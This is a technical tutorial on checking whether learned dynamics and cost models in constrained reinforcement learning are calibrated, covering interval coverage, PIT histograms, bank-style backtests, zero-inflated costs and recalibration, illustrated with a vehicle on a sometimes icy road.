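# Measuring the calibration of probabilistic cost and dynamics predictions

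## Cost and dynamics predictions, and what it means for them to be calibrated

A probabilistic prediction is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The same standard applies to learned models that predict how a machine will move and how much harm its actions will do. Control software often uses the model's uncertainty estimate to decide how close the machine may get to a limit, and if that estimate is too small, the software lets the machine get too close.

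In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step it observes a state (for a car, its position and speed) and takes an action, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that records how well the task is going. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, a non-negative number that records unwanted behaviour at a step, and a budget for the total cost of an episode, which is one run of the task. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the problem in its standard form, the constrained Markov decision process:

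maximise J_r(π, f) subject to J_c(π, f) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, f is the true dynamics of the environment, J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost, and d is the budget. Keeping cost separate from reward stops the agent from using harmful behaviour to get a high score.

Both totals are expectations. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. For example, if the budget is 5 per episode, a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 400 in one averages 4, which is within the limit.

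An agent that learns on real hardware must keep to the budget in every episode, including the early ones, when it has seen little of how the environment behaves. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which random exploratory actions would almost certainly end in a crash. The agent therefore has to predict what an action will do before taking it.

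### The two things predicted

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Most of the theory assumes that the environment follows

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + ωₜ

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, f is an unknown function and ωₜ is random noise. Even a perfect knowledge of f would leave the next state uncertain by the amount of the noise.

Models can also predict cost, either for a single step or for the rest of the episode. A cost critic is a learned function that predicts the total future cost from a state and an action. In the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, the agent adds the critic's prediction to the cost it has already accumulated, and a cautious backup policy takes over if the sum reaches the budget. Some models predict cost jointly with the dynamics and reward. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world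 model by a joint distribution over the next internal state, the next observation, the reward and the cost, given the current internal state and action.

Many cost critics output only the expected total cost. This number contains no probabilities, so we cannot check its calibration in the sense used here. Checking calibration requires a critic that predicts a distribution over the total cost, or a dynamics model that we can use to simulate many episodes and collect their total costs.

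### Distributions, quantiles and intervals

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution that a model gives for an outcome. Its cumulative distribution function F gives the predicted probability F(y) that the outcome will be y or less. The quantile at level p, written F⁻¹(p), is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least p. If the 95% quantile of an episode's cost is 12, the model gives a 95% chance that the cost will be 12 or less.

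A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. The central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, leaving 5% of the predicted probability on each side. For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is μ ± 1.645σ. A state usually has several coordinates, and it is common to give each one its own interval.

Neural networks can produce such distributions directly. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used networks with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each input x. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one observed outcome y is, apart from a constant,

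½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The second term grows when the error is large compared with the predicted variance. The first term grows with the variance, so the network can't keep the sum low by predicting a very large variance everywhere. For errors of a given size, the sum is smallest when the predicted variance equals the mean squared error.

An ensemble consists of several such networks, trained from different random starting points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five by default. They give every network equal weight and, because quantiles of the resulting mixture are awkward to compute, replace the mixture by a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance. With M networks, these are

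μ = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ²

The variance formula equals the average of the networks' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means. Suppose five networks each predict a standard deviation of 1. If their means are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the combined variance is 1.02 and the 90% interval extends 1.66 to either side of the combined mean. If their means are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the combined variance is 3 and the interval extends 2.85 to either side.

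These parts correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and the disagreement between the networks measures it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) popularized this kind of ensemble as a dynamics model. Its ensemble also has five members, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. More recently, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such an ensemble and lets the agent simulate only in regions where the ensemble's uncertainty is low enough.

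This construction does not guarantee that the intervals are right. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's variance output takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data. A road surface that the vehicle has rarely driven on is such an input. Ensemble members may disagree on it, which widens the interval, but no theorem guarantees that they will disagree enough. The Gaussian shape can also be wrong, because the cost of an episode is often exactly zero and occasionally large, while a Gaussian is symmetric and gives some probability to negative costs.

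### Calibration as a frequency

Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, sum up the general idea: outcomes should be indistinguishable from random draws from the predictive distributions. For intervals this becomes a matter of counting. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, explain that outcomes should fall inside a 90% interval about 90% of the time. Their formal definition uses quantiles. Given predictive distributions F₁, …, F_T and outcomes y₁, …, y_T, the model is calibrated if

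(number of cases with yₜ ≤ Fₜ⁻¹(p)) / T → p for every p between 0 and 1

as the number of cases T grows. The match has to hold in both directions. A 90% interval that contains 99% of outcomes is as miscalibrated as one that contains 81%, though on a safety-critical machine the errors have very different consequences.

A single transition, meaning one step from a state to the next, either lands inside its 90% interval or misses it, so one result can't confirm or refute the 90%. Calibration has to be measured over a chosen set of transitions. Marginal calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies on average over all inputs. Conditional calibration means that they match at each input, or within each named group of inputs, such as all transitions on ice. A model can have marginal calibration without conditional calibration, and the definition of Kuleshov and colleagues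 requires only marginal calibration.

Terminology varies between fields. Statisticians call the average property described here "probabilistic calibration". They use "marginal calibration" for a different requirement. As Resin and colleagues state it, the average of the stated probabilities F(y) must equal the overall share of outcomes at or below y, for every threshold y. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes that neither property implies the other.

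### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Papers that prove safety guarantees for learned models use the word in a much stronger sense. Berkenkamp and colleagues stated an early version, the "well-calibrated model". Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, gave the form that many later papers follow. Let μₙ(s, a) and σₙ(s, a) be the mean and standard deviation of the learned model in episode n. The model is calibrated if there are positive numbers βₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

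|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(s, a) for all states s, all actions a and all episodes n at once

If the state has several coordinates, the inequality applies to each one. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) make the same assumption in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* and call it "very common in literature".

The proofs need such a strong condition because they have the agent plan for the worst dynamics inside the band. If the true dynamics are certain to lie within the band, the true expected cost can be no higher than the cost the agent planned for. A single state where the true dynamics fall outside the band breaks the proof, since a policy may lead the agent there. For this reason, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, use no probabilities. Their model predicts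 a set of possible next states, and strict safety requires every state in the set to be safe, however improbable.

Average coverage provides no comparable guarantee. A model whose 99% intervals cover exactly 99% of 10,000 transitions is perfectly calibrated in the measurement sense, but it has missed 100 times, and the theoretical condition allows no misses. Coverage would also be 99% whether those misses were scattered evenly or all occurred in states where the vehicle is about to leave the road.

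The δ in the theoretical condition limits the probability that the learning process produces a band that fails anywhere, not the share of misses allowed within a band. With δ = 0.05, an average of at least 95 out of 100 repetitions of the process would produce a band that holds everywhere. The condition places no restriction on the remaining repetitions.

The two senses also differ in what the interval must contain. The theoretical band must contain f(s, a), the next state without its noise, which nobody observes, while a measured interval must contain the observed next state, noise included. The theoretical condition can therefore hold even when an observed state falls outside the band, and it can fail even when every observed state in a test set falls inside. Increasing β widens the band and can never break the theoretical condition, although it makes the agent more cautious, whereas widening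 a calibrated 90% interval spoils its calibration.

For one class of models, mathematicians can derive the condition from other assumptions. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input and becomes more certain near its data. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state a result under which the condition holds for such a model with

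βₙ = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(D/δ)))

Here D is the number of state coordinates, and γ, the maximum information gain, bounds how much the model could have learned from the observations so far. B is a limit, known in advance, on how irregular the gap between the true dynamics and the prior guess can be, measured by the norm associated with the process. The noise must be Gaussian. With illustrative values B = 1, γ = 10, D = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is about 6.5, so the band extends 6.5 standard deviations of the model's epistemic uncertainty to either side. Much of the difficulty is now in choosing B, because the guarantee depends on the engineer knowing in advance how irregular the dynamics can be. A modest B would exclude irregularities such as a sudden change of grip at the edge of an ice patch.

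There is no such result for neural networks. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are not calibrated in general, but write that the method of Kuleshov and colleagues can recalibrate them to satisfy the condition. Ganguly and colleagues also point to recalibration for networks. This conflates the two meanings of calibration. The method learns a correction from stated to observed probabilities. For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the stated 95% quantiles, it relabels those quantiles as 80% quantiles. The correction is the same in every state and, given enough data, makes the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies on average. If a model is wrong on ice, this correction alone cannot make its band hold everywhere.

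*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) defines a calibrated model as one whose predicted region contains the true next state for every state and action, and calls obtaining one "a challenging open question". In practice, it uses an ensemble of Gaussian networks and takes the set of its members' means as a rough approximation to the region. Vignola and colleagues also switch to an ensemble for their larger problems, where the result for Gaussian processes no longer applies. So even when a proof assumes that the model is calibrated, the working system usually uses a model for which we can measure only a set of frequencies.

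### A vehicle on a road that is sometimes icy

Suppose a vehicle's dynamics model predicts its position one step ahead. On 98% of transitions the road is dry, and the prediction error is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the other 2% the road is icy, and the standard deviation is 3.2. Most violations (steps on which the vehicle breaks a safety limit) happen on ice.

Two models give the same mean prediction and differ only in their intervals. The constant-width model has a 90% interval of plus or minus 1.70 for every input. An engineer could build it from any predictor that outputs a single number, by finding the distance within which 90% of the predictor's past errors fall. Kuleshov and colleagues describe this construction and say that such intervals are less useful for identifying inputs where the model is uncertain. The state-dependent model, like the Gaussian networks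 above, has a separate variance for each input, and its interval is wider on ice.

| Road | Share of transitions | Standard deviation of the error | Constant-width model, 90% interval | State-dependent model, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 98% | 1 | ± 1.70 | ± 1.645 |
| Icy | 2% | 3.2 | ± 1.70 | ± 5.26 |

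## Interval coverage and calibration curves for quantiles

The simplest check of an interval is a count. Take N test transitions, each with a stated interval from lᵢ to hᵢ and an outcome yᵢ. The empirical coverage is

ĉ = (number of cases with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ hᵢ) / N

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, call interval coverage the prediction interval coverage probability and rank it among the most common measures of stated uncertainty. A model is overconfident if its coverage is below the stated level and underconfident if its coverage is far above it. Coverage should be measured on transitions held out from training, because errors on training data are usually smaller than errors on new data.

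In the running example we can work out the coverage exactly. On a dry road, an error with standard deviation 1 stays within 1.70 in 91.1% of cases. On ice, where the standard deviation is 3.2, it does so in 40.5%. The constant-width model therefore covers

0.98 × 0.911 + 0.02 × 0.405 = 0.901

or about 90% of all transitions. The state-dependent model covers 90% on each surface and so also 90% overall. Overall coverage can't tell the two models apart.

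### Sampling error

Coverage measured on a finite test set varies by chance. If the N transitions are independent and the true coverage is c, the measured value falls within about

1.96 √(c(1 − c)/N)

of c in 95% of test sets. At c = 0.9 this margin is 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 transitions and 13 points for 20. A test set of 1,000 transitions from the running example contains only about 20 on ice, so the same data that determine the overall coverage quite well say little about coverage on ice.

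The formula is also a poor approximation for 20 transitions, since it allows coverage of up to 103%. A model with exactly 90% coverage has a 12% chance of covering all 20. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (Pernot, 2022) uses an asymmetric interval, the Wilson interval with a continuity correction. For 18 hits out of 20, it runs from 67% to 98%. Testing high levels of coverage requires larger samples. Pernot calculates that at least 150 points are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that intervals with a stated coverage of 95% really cover 99%.

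These margins assume independent transitions, and a recorded drive does not supply them. A vehicle that is on ice at one step is probably on ice at the next, so a model whose intervals are too narrow on ice tends to miss several times in close succession. Let ρₖ be the correlation between a miss at one step and a miss k steps later. The variance of the measured coverage is then larger than for independent transitions by a factor of about

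1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

Suppose that ice patches in the running example last 20 steps on average, and that errors are independent given the surface. For the constant-width model, ρ₁ is only 0.053, but the correlation fades slowly, so the factor is about 3. A drive of 1,000 steps then gives as much information as about 320 independent transitions, and the margin grows from 1.9 to 3.3 points. The state-dependent model has a 10% chance of a miss on both surfaces, so its misses are uncorrelated and its margin stays at 1.9 points.

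An ideal one-step forecast, which makes full use of everything observed so far, has independent misses even within a single drive. Clustered misses in one-step predictions are therefore a sign of a fault in the model, and they also complicate the statistical analysis. Clustered misses in predictions over many steps need not indicate a fault, because even ideal forecasts k steps ahead can have dependent errors up to k − 1 steps apart (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*).

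### How banks test the number and timing of misses

Bank risk managers have long faced the same problem with value at risk, a loss that a bank's portfolio should exceed only a stated share of the time, for example on 1% of days. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) sets out two requirements for such a bound. Misses, or days on which the loss exceeds the bound, must occur at the stated rate and be independent of each other.

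The usual test of the rate comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. Let α be the stated miss rate, I the number of misses in N cases, and α̂ = I/N. The test statistic is

2 [ I ln(α̂/α) + (N − I) ln((1 − α̂)/(1 − α)) ]

The likelihood-ratio statistic for coverage is zero when the observed rate equals the stated rate and grows as the difference between them increases. In large samples, an accurate model gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 1,000 independent transitions and 90% intervals, a model passes at this threshold if it has from 82 to 119 misses.

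The test is weak when misses are rare. Campbell cites Kupiec's result that a year of daily data gives only a 65% chance of detecting a bank that reports its 3% bound as its 1% bound. Two years of data raise the chance to about 90%.

A count of misses also ignores their timing. Under the capital rules that Campbell reviews, a bank had to hold more capital once its losses exceeded the 1% bound more than four times in 250 trading days. Four misses on consecutive days left the requirement unchanged, although they might do more damage than a larger number spread over the year. In *Testing for a serial correlation*, Malecka (2021) likewise argues for testing the timing because clustered misses can bring catastrophic losses one after another.

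The industry standard for this is Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test. It sorts the days into a four-cell table by whether there was a miss that day and whether there was one the day before. If misses are independent, they should be as frequent after a miss as after a day without one. A likelihood ratio test, like Kupiec's, then checks whether the two frequencies differ by more than chance would explain.

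For the constant-width model, with ice patches of 20 steps, the expected shares are 14.7% after a miss and 9.4% otherwise. In a drive of 1,000 steps, about 99 steps follow a miss, and the statistic for these shares is about 2.5. This is below the rejection threshold of 3.84, so the model could easily pass. With 10,000 steps the statistic is about 25, far above the threshold. Pajhede (2017), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, reports that Christoffersen's tests often fail to detect faults in simulated data that resemble financial returns, and raises the problem of dependence that extends beyond neighbouring days. On an icy road, much of the dependence extends beyond neighbouring steps. Christoffersen's later test, proposed with Denis Pelletier, uses the time between misses, so it is not limited to neighbouring days.

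### Upper bounds for cost

The value at risk is a one-sided bound, which suits a cost limit because an episode that costs less than predicted doesn't break the limit. To keep the chance of exceeding a budget at or below 5%, a planner needs the 95% quantile of the cost, F⁻¹(0.95), to be within the budget. The relevant check is how often the cost exceeds this quantile, which is the upper end of the central 90% interval.

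Two-sided coverage can be right even when costs exceed the upper bound too often. Suppose the cost of an episode is roughly Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, while the model predicts a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2.24. Its 90% interval runs from 5.3 to 12.7. About 1% of costs fall below the interval and 9% above it, so coverage is 90%, but only 5% of costs should exceed the upper bound, which is the predicted 95% quantile. Misses at each end need to be counted separately because the model's low mean and wide spread are errors that cancel in two-sided coverage.

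### The probability integral transform

Coverage tests one interval at a time. The probability integral transform, or PIT, tests all levels together by turning each outcome into a number between 0 and 1. The model first states its predictive distribution F. Once the outcome y is known, the PIT is

u = F(y)

which is the probability that the model gave to an outcome of y or less. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ it is Φ((y − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the model predicts a position of 2 with standard deviation 1 and the vehicle ends up at 3.2, then u = Φ(1.2) = 0.88.

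An outcome is at or below the model's p-quantile exactly when its PIT is at or below p. A model is probabilistically calibrated if, over all inputs, this happens in a share p of cases for every p. The PIT values are then uniform on 0 to 1, and their histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Gneiting and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933 and recommend 10 or 20 bins. Pernot adds a band showing how much the bin counts should vary by chance, using a Poisson distribution whose mean is the number of values divided by the number of bins. With 1,000 independent values and 20 bins, the expected count is 50 per bin and the 95% band runs from 37 to 64, so on average about one bin will fall outside the band even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

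Departures from a flat histogram have typical shapes:

| Shape | What happens to the outcomes | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| U, high at both ends | Too many fall in the tails of the prediction | Overconfidence: distributions too narrow |
| Hump, high in the middle | Too many fall near the centre | Underconfidence: distributions too wide |
| Slope, rising to the right | Too many exceed the prediction | Bias: predictions too low |
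| Slope, falling to the right | Too many fall short of the prediction | Bias: predictions too high |

*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* illustrates the first two with Gaussian predictions of standard deviation 0.5 and 2. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the narrow prediction puts 41% of the PIT values into the two outermost of 20 bins, and the wide prediction puts 0.1% there. A calibrated prediction would put 10% there.

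The same histogram also shows the coverage of a central interval. With 20 bins, the outcomes inside the 90% interval fall in the 18 central bins. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) notes that uniform PIT values imply correct coverage for all central intervals. The converse is false. In the cost example above, coverage was correct at 90%, but the histogram would slope upwards.

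Many models give samples instead of a formula for F. An agent might simulate 19 episodes to predict the cost of the next one. The real cost has a rank from 1 to 20 among the simulated costs, and a histogram of these ranks over many episodes replaces the PIT histogram. Weather forecasters do this routinely with ensembles of simulations and call the result a verification rank histogram.

The variance of the PIT values summarizes dispersion in a single number. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call a forecast underdispersed if this variance is larger than 1/12 (about 0.083), the variance of a uniform distribution on 0 to 1, and overdispersed if it is smaller. They also show that averaging several predictive distributions tends to increase dispersion. For the ensembles of networks described earlier, averaging can therefore improve calibration when the individual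 networks are overconfident, but it can make the combined forecast underconfident when they are already well calibrated.

Dependence between the PIT values complicates formal tests of uniformity, and with enough data these tests reject almost any real model. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes software for epidemic forecasts, warns that such a test penalizes slight miscalibration so heavily that models become hard to compare.

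A faulty model can also produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a forecaster, devised by Thomas Hamill, who picks at random among a prediction that is too high, one that is too low and one that is too wide. Over 10,000 cases the faults cancelled and the histogram was almost perfectly flat, with 89.5% of outcomes inside the 90% intervals.

### The calibration curve

Kuleshov and colleagues plot the PIT values as a curve. Choose levels p₁ < p₂ < … < pₘ between 0 and 1. For each level calculate

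p̂ⱼ = (number of cases with uₜ ≤ pⱼ) / T

where T is the number of test cases, and plot p̂ⱼ against pⱼ. A calibrated model gives points close to the diagonal. The curve is the cumulative version of the PIT histogram, so the two contain the same information. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use both to check learned dynamics models.

A small example shows the calculation. A dynamics model makes ten Gaussian predictions of a vehicle's position:

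| Case | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Outcome | Standardized error | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 0.14 |
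| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.05 | −1.9 | 0.03 |

The standardized error is the outcome minus the predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation. Counting the PIT values at or below five levels gives the curve:

| Stated level p | Cases with PIT ≤ p | Observed share p̂ | Gap p̂ − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
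| 0.7 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

An overconfident model's curve lies above the diagonal at low quantile levels and below it at high levels. An underconfident model's curve shows the reverse. If the predictions are consistently too low, the whole curve lies below the diagonal.

The difference between the observed frequencies at two quantiles is the coverage of the interval between them. The interval between the 10% and 90% quantiles should contain 80% of outcomes, but here it contains 0.7 − 0.3 = 40%. A calibrated model would cover four or fewer of ten outcomes only 0.6% of the time, so even this small sample is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. The variance of the PIT values, 0.157, also suggests overconfidence.

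### Reducing the curve to one number

To compare many models, researchers usually condense the curve. Kuleshov and colleagues add up the squared gaps, if desired with a weight wⱼ for each level:

cal = Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

With all weights equal to 1, the ten cases above score 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.10. With the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, the same cases score 0.19. The sum depends on the number of levels, so scores are comparable only if they use the same levels.

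The mean absolute gap avoids this problem. It is a form of expected calibration error (ECE) that averages over probability levels, and in the example it is 0.12 with either five or nine levels. The area between the curve and the diagonal is the continuous version of this average. If we join the five points and the ends of the diagonal with straight lines, the area is 0.10. Pernot puts a 95% confidence band around the curve and questions the calibration if the area between the curve and the diagonal exceeds half the area of the band.

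All of these numbers discard the direction of the error. Suppose one model's 95% bound on cost holds in 90% of episodes and another's holds in all of them. The gap is 0.05 for both, but costs exceed the first bound twice as often as stated and never exceed the second. An average over levels also gives little weight to misses in the far tail. If costs exceed a 99% bound three times as often as they should, the gap at that level is only 0.02. Even a perfectly calibrated model scores slightly above zero on a finite sample.

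The choice of measure can decide which model looks better. Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 26 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting results, sometimes even on whether recalibration had helped. They note that this lets a researcher pick whichever measure makes a method look successful. An earlier comparison of four measures on four synthetic datasets found the score of Kuleshov and colleagues to be the most stable, whereas Wibbeke and colleagues favour measures that also take the size of the stated uncertainty into account. For a cost limit, it seems safer to report the curve itself, or at least its values at the levels the planner uses.

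### Costs that are mostly zero

The PIT of a perfect model is uniform only if F is continuous. For costs, F is usually not continuous, because most steps and many whole episodes incur no cost. If a model gives an 80% chance of zero cost, F jumps from 0 to 0.8 at zero. Every episode without cost then has a PIT of 0.8, and the histogram has a tall spike there and nothing to its left, even if the model is perfect.

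The remedy is to spread the outcomes at a jump evenly over the height of the jump. In the form that Gneiting and Ranjan give, the randomized PIT is

u = F(y⁻) + V · [F(y) − F(y⁻)]

where F(y⁻) is the value of F just below y, or in other words the probability of an outcome strictly less than y, and V is a fresh random number from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. Where F has no jump, the bracket is zero and u is the ordinary F(y). For zero cost F(y⁻) is 0, so u is a random number between 0 and the predicted probability of zero cost. Meteorologists treat dry days in the same way. For a day without rain, *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) draws the PIT uniformly between zero and the forecast probability of no rain.

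Suppose the model gives an 80% chance of zero cost in every episode, but only 70% of episodes have zero cost. Over 1,000 episodes, the 700 zeros spread over the range from 0 to 0.8 and the other 300 values fall between 0.8 and 1. In a histogram with ten bins, the first eight hold about 88 values each. If the model is right about how large the positive costs are, the last two hold about 150 each. The step at 0.8 shows that the model underestimates how often costs occur.

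Some costs are whole numbers, such as the number of collisions in an episode. F then jumps at every possible value, and for a count y the formula gives a u drawn uniformly between F(y − 1) and F(y). *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) uses this version for products whose sales are also mostly zero. The random draws make the histogram differ slightly each time. To avoid this, one can divide each outcome evenly among the bins that its jump spans.

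Randomization restores the flat histogram but adds no information. If a model gives every episode a 95% chance of zero cost, every positive cost has a predicted cumulative probability between 0.95 and 1, which is the last bin of a 20-bin histogram. The histogram can then show whether costs occur as often as predicted, but not whether their predicted sizes are right. Checking the sizes requires finer bins near 1 and enough episodes with positive cost to fill them.

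Zeros also distort two-sided coverage. When more than 5% of the predicted probability is at zero, the 5% quantile is zero and no cost can fall below it. A perfectly calibrated model's central 90% interval will then typically cover 95% of the costs, and a coverage of 90% would mean that costs exceed the upper end twice as often as they should. Gaussian predictions can also need the randomized PIT if their probability below zero is moved to zero, because this produces a jump there. Gneiting and colleagues did this in a case study of wind speed, which like cost cannot be negative.

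### States with several coordinates

The next state of a vehicle includes its position, heading and speed, and perhaps many more coordinates. Researchers usually calculate coverage, or the calibration curve, separately for each one, which does not give the coverage of the state as a whole. If four coordinates each have a 90% interval and their errors are independent, all four fall inside their intervals in only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of cases. With 20 coordinates, this drops to 12%. If the errors are dependent, joint coverage for four coordinates can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Using a 97.5% interval for each of the four guarantees joint coverage of at least 90%, provided that each interval has its stated coverage, but these intervals are often wider than necessary.

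A model that predicts correlations can state a joint region directly. For a Gaussian with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the natural region is the ellipsoid of states y with

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ q

where q is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coordinates. For four coordinates and 90% coverage, q is 7.78. Checking the region again comes down to counting how many observed states fall inside it.

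Separate checks also miss errors in the predicted correlations. Suppose two coordinates have errors with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, and the vehicle's distance from the edge of the road depends on their sum. A model that predicts each coordinate's distribution correctly but treats the errors as independent predicts a standard deviation of 1.41 for the sum, when the true value is 1.90. Its 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes for each coordinate but only 78% for the sum.

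*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) describes a general way to find such errors. One chooses a pre-rank function, which turns a whole state into a single number, and calculates the PIT of the observed number under the distribution that the model implies for it. The method tests for auto-calibration, which means that among all cases given the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The PIT values of an auto-calibrated model are uniform for every pre-rank function, so a histogram that clearly departs from uniform for any one function is evidence against the model. In a safety test, the obvious function to choose is the quantity on which the limit depends, here the distance from the edge of the road.

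### Recalibration by a single map

The calibration curve can also serve as a correction. Let R(p) be the true share of outcomes that fall at or below the model's p-quantile. Kuleshov and colleagues replace each predictive distribution F by

F_new(y) = R(F(y))

In the ten cases above, 70% of outcomes fell below the stated 90% quantile, so R(0.9) = 0.7 and the old 90% quantile becomes the new 70% quantile. If we interpolate linearly between the points of the curve, R reaches 0.9 at p = 0.967, so the new 90% quantile is the old 96.7% quantile. For a prediction with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, this moves the 90% quantile from 3.28 to 3.83.

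In practice, R has to be estimated from data, by calculating the PIT values on a calibration set separate from the training set and fitting a curve to their observed frequencies. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases, because a distribution function cannot decrease. They advise checking the corrected model on a further set of data, because it will look good on the data used to fit the correction. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) states the underlying result: if R is the exact distribution function of the PIT values, the corrected forecasts are probabilistically calibrated, meaning that their own PIT values are uniform.

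Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight standard datasets. For a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty with a distribution over its weights, the sum of squared gaps fell on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two, where the model was already fairly well calibrated. Malik and colleagues added the correction to reinforcement learning. After each round of experience, such as driving, their agent splits its recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set. It retrains the dynamics model on the first, refits R on the second, and then plans with the corrected model.

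Because R is the same in every state, each corrected quantile of a Gaussian prediction lies the same number of predicted standard deviations from the mean everywhere. If a model's intervals are too narrow on ice and too wide on dry road, R can only be a compromise between the two, determined largely by dry road, which accounts for 98% of the transitions.

Suppose a model for the running example predicts a standard deviation of 1 in every state. Its 90% interval, ±1.645, covers 90% of outcomes on dry road, 39% on ice and 89% overall. Recalibration with plenty of data widens the interval to ±1.70 everywhere, which gives the constant-width model. Overall coverage rises to 90% and coverage on ice to 40%. If the correction applies to all probability levels, the PIT histogram over all transitions becomes flat and the calibration curve follows the diagonal.

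## Sharpness and scoring rules

A model can pass every check of marginal calibration without using its inputs. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Bröcker points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that the overall frequency is always a reliable forecast, although most people would call it uninformative. A dynamics model could similarly ignore the state and action and always predict the overall distribution of next positions. Its 90% intervals would contain 90% of outcomes, but its predictions would be the same whether the vehicle braked or accelerated, so a planner could not use them to choose between the two.

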